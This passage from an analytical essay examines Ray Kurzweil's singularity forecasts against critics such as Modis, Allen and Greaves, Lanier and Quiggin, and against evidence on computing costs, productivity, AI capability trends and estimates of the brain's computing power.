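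Engineers would then run the brain's methods on electronic circuits, which in 2001 were already about ten million times faster than neurons. Machines can also copy what they learn to other machines. Kurzweil's company spent years training a computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could load the result in seconds, whereas a person who knows French can't download that knowledge into somebody else. For these reasons he thinks a machine that reaches human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it".

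Kurzweil gives more support for the step from human-level to superhuman machines than Vinge did in 1993. But speed and copying alone produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like a human's but faster.

In the last stage, people merge with the machines. The tiny robots would connect neurons to outside computers and give each person perhaps a million times the brain's hundred trillion connections. Good and Vinge mostly worried about how people would fare beside superior machines, but Kurzweil expects the superior minds to be our descendants or ourselves. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who would make a century's progress in an hour, since a million hours is about 114 years. This assumes that experiments speed up along with the thinking.

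### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's hardware curve puts the arrival of a $1,000 computer with the computing power of a human brain between 2019 and 2023, and he expected an average personal computer in 2029 to match a thousand brains. His later date of 2029 for human-level machines therefore depends on his forecast for software. He supports that forecast only with a list of promising models and the claim that scanning improves exponentially, not with a fitted curve like the one for computing prices.

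The basis for 2045, the date of the singularity itself, is looser still, since any such date depends on a chosen threshold. *The Singularity Is Near* defines the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes of extending minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. If both figures measure the same thing, the expected gain has shrunk by a factor of between ten and a thousand, while the date has stayed the same.

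The 2024 book keeps the law and both dates but changes some of the reasoning. Kurzweil now states the law mainly for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from the one year he gave in 2001 and 2005. He also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which agrees with the sixteen-month doubling. On the 2005 curve, the gain would have reached 11,200 times by 2019 and about 220,000 times by 2023. Kurzweil's own figures therefore show that growth stayed exponential but did not speed up as the double exponential required.

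Kurzweil's expected route to the software has also changed. In 2009 he expected human-level AI to come from understanding the brain well enough to reproduce its methods. By 2024 he was pointing to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which he described as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Developers built the large language models he cites as progress without scanning a brain in the detail he once described. He deserves some credit, because in 2001 he also suggested training neural networks to read and then giving them all the world's literature, though he called copying the brain the "most compelling" option. If machines do reach human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but for reasons rather different from those he first gave.

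Brain scanning matters less in the new version than brain extension. Kurzweil expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud, which would add layers of virtual neurons. He presents this as the reason AI will extend people rather than compete with them.

### If the estimate is wrong by a billion

Kurzweil's favourite defence of his dates appears in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion published in *Partisan Review*. The critic Edward Rothstein said that Kurzweil had persuaded him to rethink how technology changes, but suspected that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that this would hardly matter. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the date would be delayed by nine years; a factor of a million would delay it by seventeen years, and a factor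 of a billion by twenty-six.

The arithmetic is sound. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and a factor of a billion about thirty, so his answers assume a doubling roughly every ten or eleven months. His formula can be tested with the figure in his appendix for simulating every neuron in detail, 10^19, which is a thousand times the one he normally uses. This moves the date from 2023 to about 2031. At the sixteen-month doubling time of the 2024 book, the three delays grow to about 13, 27 and 40 years, so an error of a factor of a billion would push the $1,000 brain into the 2060s. That delay is longer than the one he conceded to Rothstein, but the date is still within the lifetime of many people now alive.

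All of these figures assume that the exponential trend continues for as long as the correction requires. If computing improves only another hundredfold, it won't make up for a thousandfold error in nine years, or ever. The defence is useful against critics who accept the trend but dispute the brain estimate, such as the 1992 workshop participants who suspected that neurons are far more powerful than the estimate assumes.

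Kurzweil's argument is much less useful against the worry that nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence. If the estimated number of operations is too low, enough doublings of computing power will make up the difference, but doublings don't by themselves supply a missing theory. Suppose that engineers in 1950 had received a computer as fast as today's best. They could have multiplied numbers very quickly, but they wouldn't have known how to program it to understand a sentence, even if it had been a billion times faster. Extra power can help indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas or train larger networks, but Kurzweil's figures of nine, seventeen and twenty-six years don't account for how much it helps.

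Kurzweil answers that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially. In 2009 he said that both the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data from them were doubling every year. He often compares this to the Human Genome Project, which critics thought would take thousands of years at the speed of the early machines, but which finished on time. However, the genome's sequencers knew they had about three billion letters to read, so they could always calculate how much remained. Researchers can measure the data from brain scans in the same way, but nobody knows how many ideas are needed to explain those data, or can tell whether doubling the scans doubles understanding or increases it only slightly.

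## Whether technological acceleration is a law

Kurzweil's answers to his critics assume that exponential growth will last as long as his predictions require. He calls this growth a law, but his evidence is a set of curves that fit past data. He is not the first to infer a law from such curves. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. Adams later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

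### Modis and the ceiling

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. He starts from a standard rule for natural growth, which is that the rate of growth depends both on how much has grown already and on how much is left to grow. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly when few people know it, fast when half of them do, and slowly again when almost everyone has heard it. The rule leads to the logistic formula:

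X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Suppose that something starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and compare this with a logistic curve that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth over the last two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7.9 | 99% |
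| 10 | 32 | 31 | 97% |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 89% |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 80% |
| 18 | 512 | 339 | 66% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |

After five doublings the curves differ by only 3 per cent. Ten years later, one is twice as high as the other.

Modis thinks most people would agree that the logistic and exponential curves have parted once they differ by 15 per cent. This happens when the logistic curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, with about sevenfold growth still to come. He connects this with the "knee", Kurzweil's name for the point where an exponential suddenly seems to take off. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves if you stretch the vertical axis and disappears on a logarithmic chart. The nearest thing to a knee would be the time when growth begins to seriously affect society, which Modis places at between 7 and 13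 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. He concludes that the trends Kurzweil relies on can grow at most about fourteenfold after their knees, which is too little for a singularity.

The general point is sound, and Kurzweil accepts it for single technologies. Modis's factor of fourteen is much less well supported, because he needs to know a trend's ceiling before he can say what percentage of it the trend has reached. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that many trends were approaching the knees of their curves, and by his own figures computing per dollar has grown 11,200-fold since then.

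Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict a ceiling. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off in the late 2020s. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson chip, which had about 3 billion transistors, so his forecast implied a ceiling of under 25 billion. Ten years later Nvidia released the H100, an AI chip with 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for the time being at 33 per cent of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

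Modis's two forecasts of world population are even further apart. An S-curve fitted to the data since 1900 levels off a little above nine billion people, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700. Modis regards a forecast that far ahead as closer to fiction than to science, and he puts the uncertainty in the second ceiling at up to 75 per cent either way. Even so, the same method gives ceilings that differ by a factor of nearly two hundred, depending on where the data start.

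Kurzweil's main defence is his chain of S-curves. Modis replies that such chains follow larger S-curves, which level off too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then hardly any were left to find. This shows that a chain can end, but not that the chain of computing technologies will end before 2045.

### Five milestones that didn't arrive

Modis has also tried to test the acceleration of history as a whole. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he revisits a list of 28 milestones he had compiled in 2002 from thirteen sources. It runs from the Big Bang to the internet, which he dates to 1995. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

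ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the importance, the same for every milestone, and ΔT is the gap before the next one. The shorter the gap, the more complexity the milestone added.

He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. They matched the past about equally well, except for the most recent point, which the exponential overestimated. But they gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

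| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The update began as a talk in 2021. If the exponential trend had held, five new milestones as important as the internet or nuclear energy would have occurred by then, but Modis had found none.

This prediction did fail, but it was more extreme than ordinary exponential growth. On Modis's curve, the gaps between milestones shrink exponentially with the number of the milestone, not with time, so each gap is a little under half the one before. Gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the curve requires infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 doesn't commit him to that.

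Extrapolating curves of this kind has failed before. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an equation Heinz von Foerster published in 1960 describes the past growth of world population almost perfectly and becomes infinite around 2027. Population growth has slowed instead. The same paper finds a nearly identical curve in lists of milestones, and interprets that date as the point when change will probably start to slow down.

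*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023, two years after Modis's talk, as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came fourteen years later than the exponential curve required and ten years earlier than the logistic curve had forecast, so the logistic curve was only slightly more accurate.

Modis now restricts the list to fourteen human milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and expects the next one in about 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) concludes from this list that complexity may be at its historical peak. Since the Renaissance, the gaps between milestones have been 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They have shrunk less regularly than an exponential requires, which is some evidence for his view. But the latest gap is the shortest, so his data contain no decline. The peak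 comes from the fitted curve, which puts it after the last measured point. If the next milestone arrives in 2035, the gap will be twelve years and Modis will have to move the peak.

The assumption of equal importance also has strange results. The gap after the industrial revolution was 103 years and the gap after the internet was 28, so by Modis's formula the internet added nearly four times as much complexity as the industrial revolution. He describes the measure as approximate, and in the 2026 paper he calls the future direction of change an open question.

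His physical reason for expecting a decline is an analogy with cream in coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when it has fully mixed, but complicated while the cream is swirling. But a cup left alone receives no new energy or ingredients, whereas the Earth gets energy from the sun and people keep making new things. The analogy shows how complexity can rise and fall, but gives no reason to think that society is halfway through such a process.

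### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil's version of the milestone argument is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall roughly along a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

Kelly criticises Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he wrote for his blog, The Technium, about twenty years ago and recently reposted. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, he found that the singularity should be happening now. Kelly argues that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. A chart drawn in 1800 would also have shown the singularity as imminent. Ordinary charts of exponential growth have the same problem, since the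 curve always looks steepest at the end, wherever it ends.

A simple version of the effect uses events that happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so plotting the gaps against those times gives a straight line. Anyone in 1800 who chose events at the same distances from 1800 would have drawn the same line.

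But they would have needed different events. If the list is fixed and the "present" is 2000, Franklin could not have included the last two events, which happened in 1900 and 1990. The latest event he knew of would have been 800 years old, so his line would have ended with a long gap. Kelly's objection therefore works against any exponential, but against a list of milestones only if people in every period pick out their own recent past as especially eventful.

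The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that people devote about as much memory to the last century as to the few centuries before it, and about as much again to the few thousand years before those. A list of important events compiled this way would show acceleration towards the present even if such events had always happened at a constant rate.

Modis raised the same worry about his own data. Someone told him he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He answers that his curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the highest importance in so short a time. This is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the opposite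 danger, that people overrate recent events, and his latest milestone was only two years old when he added it.

The biologist PZ Myers complained that the choice of events on Kurzweil's chart was arbitrary. How events are grouped matters as much as which ones are included. Modis treats nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA as a single milestone at about 1950. If he counted them separately, they would be only a few years apart, with a gap of some forty years before the internet, and twentieth-century progress would appear to speed up and then slow down.

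Kurzweil replied by plotting events from fifteen separate lists, including those of an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, which together showed the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but a poor one to Schmidhuber, because the compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date, and people who share a bias will agree with one another. The lists are also not fully independent of the argument about acceleration. Modis says that Kurzweil's charts present the data behind Modis's own 28 milestones, which Modis had read as evidence for an S-curve.

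### What economists have found

Economists have better data, because they can measure what technology does to output, prices and wages.

The most direct test is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Nordhaus built a model of an economy in which computing causes runaway growth, worked out how economic statistics should change as runaway growth approaches, and compared these predictions with American data. Contrary to the predictions, productivity growth hadn't sped up, the stock of capital, such as machines and software, hadn't grown faster and faster relative to output, and consumers on the whole hadn't spent a rising share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheaper. As predicted, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital had risen, and so had the share of computers and software in the total stock of capital. Nordhaus concluded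 that the singularity was not near. His data mostly predate the current AI systems, so they can't show whether those systems will change the result.

Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the greatest changes in ordinary life came between 1870 and 1970, with electricity, running water, cars and modern medicine. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. If technology as a whole were accelerating as Kurzweil says, growth should have been faster in the later period.

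deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, makes a similar case with infant mortality. In the United States, about 100 babies in every 1,000 died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970, and a little under 6 do now. Most of the improvement came before the digital age. On a logarithmic scale, however, there is much less of a slowdown. From 1900 to 1950 the rate fell by a little over 2 per cent a year, and it has fallen by a little over 2 per cent a year since 1970. Someone who counts lives saved will see a curve that flattened long ago, while someone who uses Kurzweil's kind of chart will see steady exponential progress. Neither will see acceleration.

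*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, found that keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

Their result is awkward for Kurzweil's equations, which make growth proportional to resources. With eighteen times the researchers, chips that used to double in two years should double in about six weeks. They still took about two years. So exponential progress in chips was real, but it lasted only because exponentially growing effort paid for it. Modis draws attention to the slowing growth of world population, which by his fit peaked in 1997, and thinks innovation will slow about 25 years behind it. If each doubling needs more researchers and the supply of people stops growing, progress will slow down unless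 something other than people can do the research. (Whether AI can is a separate question.)

### Cheap computing in an ordinary economy

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin explained how computing can improve so quickly while the economy improves so slowly. He saw little need to change the review when he reposted it in 2012, and he reissued it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*.

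Quiggin waited six weeks for his copy of the book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship, though he could have downloaded whole shelves of books in minutes. He thought this was typical. Outside computing and communications, he wrote, change had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. The biotechnology example is weaker now, since researchers designed and tested covid vaccines in under a year.

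He now considers the part of the review about demand the most relevant. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), his introduction to a further reissue in November, he briefly states the question as whether people buy enough extra computing when it gets cheaper to raise their total spending on it.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If people buy twice as much, spending stays the same. If they buy 2.2 times as much, spending rises by 10 per cent, and after ten such halvings it has grown about 2.6-fold. If they buy only 1.8 times as much, ten halvings reduce spending to about a third. A small difference in how people respond therefore decides whether computing takes over the economy or shrinks to a minor item, like salt. Quiggin says that for decades purchases have roughly doubled with each halving in price, and the share of information technology in the economy has stayed roughly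 constant.

If computing's share of the economy stays constant, exponential growth in computing produces only steady growth in the economy. For example, if computing stays at 4 per cent of the economy and grows by 40 per cent a year, it adds about 1.6 percentage points to economic growth every year, even after computing power has grown a millionfold.

This is a stronger objection than the S-curve because it counts against the singularity even if Kurzweil is right about exponential growth. But it depends on people continuing to respond as they have in the past. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents, if anyone builds them, would spread AI through most of the economy. He finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others much the same, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. He adds that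 nobody can tell for sure.

### Trends in computing and AI

The trend most relevant to Kurzweil's forecast is how much computing a dollar buys. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months, already longer than his 2005 curve predicted. Honigmann, reviewing that book for the *Spectator*, puts the figure at about 12 million computations per second per dollar in 2005 and 48 billion by the time of the review. That is a 4,000-fold gain, or a doubling about every nineteen months. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

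These estimates differ partly because they count different operations on different machines. All of them show exponential growth, but at a slower rate than Kurzweil predicted in 2005. Slower growth does not by itself imply a logistic curve, or S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then slows. An average doubling time of sixteen or nineteen months over almost two decades suggests instead that computing was never on the steeper path he predicted.

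Measures of AI itself are more favourable to Kurzweil. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into a single score. A test can't measure further progress once models get nearly everything right, so the index links overlapping tests, much as Kurzweil links overlapping technologies. The best score rose from about 126 in March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4, to about 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. Since then the pace has been fairly steady, at about 14 or 15 points a year.

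The index shows one change of speed followed by a nearly straight line. It is impossible to say whether that amounts to exponential progress, because a point on the index has no natural meaning. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 is as large a step as going from 130 to 140, or ten times larger.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the recent values by up to a fifth. Other estimates from 2026 give a doubling time of about four months.

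On either figure, AI has recently improved faster than the longer trend. But by May 2026 METR could say only that the best model it had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its existing tasks therefore cannot show whether AI progress is now starting to level off or accelerating further.

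Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a dispute over whether progress in AI is speeding up. The technologist Ramez Naam sees no sign that it is. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think it has sped up, but at a rising cost for each step. METR found an acceleration in late 2025 at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though it relied on Anthropic's private data and internal capability index.

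None of this is evidence about technology in general. Epoch AI's index covers only AI models, and METR's horizon covers mainly software tasks. Computing per dollar is broader, since almost every industry uses computers, but it measures an input, not what people achieve with it. Productivity is the only measure that covers the whole economy, and it gives Kurzweil the least support.

### How long it would take to tell

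On a logistic curve, growth slows in a predictable way. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth, which is hard to notice. At 50 per cent it has fallen by half, so the doubling time is twice as long as it was at the start, and nobody could miss it. Getting from the first point to the second takes a little over three of the original doubling times. The wait therefore depends on how fast the quantity grows:

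| Series | Doubling time | From 10 to 50 per cent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About 4 months | About 1 year |
| Computing per dollar | 16 months to 2.5 years | About 4 to 8 years |
| American output, at 2.5 per cent growth a year | About 28 years | Nearly 90 years |

METR's series could give the earliest answer if it had enough tasks that take a skilled person weeks. A doubling time that lengthened from four months to eight over about a year would favour a logistic curve, while a steady four months would show only that any ceiling was not close. No amount of data can rule out a distant ceiling, so the evidence can count heavily against Kurzweil but can never prove that he has found a law.

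Kurzweil could also reply to any slowdown that one method had run its course and the next would soon take over. To keep this from excusing every slowdown, the two sides would have to agree in advance how long a gap is too long. His own chart of computing suggests a limit, since its slowest doubling time is three years. A decade or more of slower doubling would be worse than anything he counted as normal. The graphics processors, with a doubling time of two and a half years, are close to that limit.

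The obvious test of whether technology in general is accelerating is growth in output per hour. This growth would have to exceed the 2.8 per cent a year that Gordon found for 1920 to 1970, and do so for well over a decade, because the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s faded after about ten years.

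## Whether enough computing power brings intelligence

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, as Kurzweil predicts, somebody still has to know what to run on the chips. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield compares computing power with marble. A cathedral may need 150,000 tons of marble, but it also needs a design and builders who can carry it out. Winfield thinks human-level robots will require new theories of intelligence and development, and he doesn't expect them by 2029, 2039 or 2049.

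Kurzweil accepts part of this objection. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In June 2013 the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 reached about 3.4 × 10^16 calculations per second, well above the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil estimates for a brain, but showed no sign of intelligence, which confirmed that hardware alone isn't sufficient. The dispute is over how hard it is to find the right software and whether more computing power helps.

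### Lanier's overnight index

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly improves as computers get faster. Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, even saw a "reverse Moore's Law", under which software grows slower and more bloated until it uses up the extra power of new chips. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching, but his new laptop, though far faster in every respect, had to run overnight to do it.

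One reason he gave is that work often grows faster than the amount of data. A program that compares every file with every other does four times the work when the number of files doubles. With 32 times as many files, it takes 32 times as long even on a computer 32 times as fast. Another reason is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so one part slows down the rest. In his laptop, the disks had grown faster than the connections to them. He also complained of "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends. Large programs accumulate old code that was never meant to work together, and programmers in a hurry to exploit the next chip make the problem worse.

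Lanier wasn't sure whether software is unwieldy because of programmers or by nature, but he suspected the latter. He pointed out that in both computers and biology, the layers that change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore doubted that a neural network could grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it.

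Kurzweil replied that software had improved. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year.

Even those estimates support much of Lanier's complaint. Over thirty years, a six-year doubling makes programmers 32 times as productive, while a one-year doubling makes computing about a billion times cheaper. Productivity is also the wrong measure if nobody knows what program to write.

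Kurzweil's speech example is a better answer to Lanier's argument about brittleness. The vocabulary a dollar could buy grew 10,000-fold in 16 years, without anyone writing rules for each word. Kurzweil said his field relied on "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks, which can behave in complex ways that their designers never programmed. Lanier's argument is much weaker for programs that learn than for code that people write line by line.

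### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument in steps, which reduce to these:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
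3. Progress on all three is too slow and irregular to succeed by 2045.

The complexity brake is their main reason for the third step. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that studying a natural system more deeply usually requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for its own job. They also deny that discoveries follow a timetable. They conclude, in a passage quoted on the website *Existential risk from AI*, that without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition" nobody can create the software that would start a singularity.

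Kurzweil replied a week later in the same magazine. According to the extract in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he began by complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of his book, apparently without reading the book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments.

Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also arise from vast numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thinks technology projects average out in the same way. But averaging works only if the events are largely independent. Chipmakers buy their equipment from the same few suppliers and face the same physical limits, so one obstacle can stop them all at once.

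His argument from the genome is stronger. If every structure in the brain had its own design, he said, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome. In 2001 he had put that at 800 million bytes, or 23 million without the repetition. Most of the brain's wiring must therefore come from repeated patterns, chance and experience. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern recognisers of broadly similar design.

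This is a good reply to the claim that every structure is unique. But it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, because short instructions can have consequences that are very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. The genome also works only inside a living cell. Someone who had all 23 million bytes would still need to know how the cell turns them into a brain.

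AI Impacts noted that Allen and Greaves, in arguing for a complexity brake, gave no measure of how fast research was moving or how far it had to go. Their argument therefore can't give a date. Suppose that in 2011 ten discoveries remained, the first would take two years, and each would take 10 per cent longer than the one before. Research would be slowing down, but the last discovery would still arrive in about 2043, in time for Kurzweil's singularity. If research slowed more sharply, with each discovery taking 20 per cent longer, the last would arrive in about 2063.

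The weakest part of the critics' argument is the assumption that building a mind from scratch requires a theory of how minds work. They compared a brain scan to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, and argued that no one could simulate the bird's flight from the diagram alone. That is true, but engineers built aeroplanes without simulating a bird.

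Kurzweil could not easily press this point, because he largely shared the assumption. He protested that he had never proposed to simulate a brain without understanding it. *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, noted this agreement between the two sides at the time. However, Kurzweil had told Lanier in 2001 that studying the brain was not the only route, which left him a possible reply.

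### A target eight powers of ten wide

How much computing power it takes to match a human brain is very uncertain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One method, which counts the signals passing through synapses and adds an allowance for what neurons do with them, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

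*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Beniaguev, Segev and London, shows how the number could be so high. The researchers trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. Each artificial "neuron" in such a network only adds up its inputs and applies a fixed rule, and it took five to eight layers of them to imitate the cell well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

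Running a seven-layer network of this kind takes roughly 10^10 operations per second. Multiplied by 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10^21 for a brain, or 50,000 times Kurzweil's estimate. The table shows how far each figure would move his date for a $1,000 brain, if computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of the range | 10^13 | 15 years earlier |
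| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 6 years earlier |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | None |
| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10^17 | 3 years later |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 10^21 | 21 years later |

The figure in the last row is probably much too high. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same model cell with a differently designed unit that had under ten thousand adjustable numbers, while the deep network had millions. The study by Beniaguev and his co-authors measured how hard a neuron is to imitate with one particular kind of network, and a mind may not require such exact imitation of neurons.

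In the worst case that Vinge reported from the 1992 workshop, computers fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 66 years if computing power doubled every two years, but about 50 if it doubled every 18 months, in which case computers would match the brain's power in 2042.

The fastest supercomputers have kept slightly ahead of that schedule. The top machine in the first Top500 ranking, published in June 1993, ran at about 60 billion operations per second. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, runs at 1.7 × 10^18, about 29 million times as fast. In Vinge's worst case, it would still be about 340 times too slow. On Carlsmith's central estimate, it could do the work of 1,700 brains if the necessary software existed.

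### Broad ability without a theory

Large language models are the best evidence on who was right about the software. A developer starts with a neural network whose connections have random strengths, or "weights", and gives it an enormous amount of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and an algorithm works out how to change each weight so that the prediction would have been a little better. It repeats this trillions of times. Nobody gives the network rules of grammar or a theory of cognition, and nobody scans a brain. (The idea of artificial neurons came from biology, but from a much cruder picture of it than Kurzweil wanted to use.)

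In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the same year, Kaplan and colleagues measured how prediction improves with size. The model's average error, L, falls with the computation used in training, C, roughly as

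L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11 per cent. This is an observed regularity, like Moore's law, and it doesn't predict which abilities will appear at a given level of error.

These results refute the claim that useful general software cannot be built without a deep understanding of cognition. Allen and Greaves also complained that AI systems were brittle and could not generalise beyond their specialities. That was fair in 2011, but a single model now writes programs, summarises contracts and proves theorems. Researchers still only partly understand how the trained networks do these things, so the complexity brake may well be real, though it slowed efforts to explain these systems more than efforts to build them.

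Evidence from AI also counts against Lanier's reverse Moore's law. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so software was improving faster than chips. The same study found that growth in computation contributed even more to the models' progress than better methods did. This is the opposite of what the marble comparison would suggest, because computing power, unlike marble, can be used to search for a design.

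Winfield had considered one such search and thought it hopelessly expensive. An engineer might evolve a mind in simulation without understanding it, at a cost of

E = gpe

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. For a creature with a brain as complex as a human's, he put e at about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). He multiplied this by a million, which he considered very optimistic, to cover the generations, the populations and the failed attempts. The total was 100,000 exajoules, nearly 200 years of the world's energy use in 2010.

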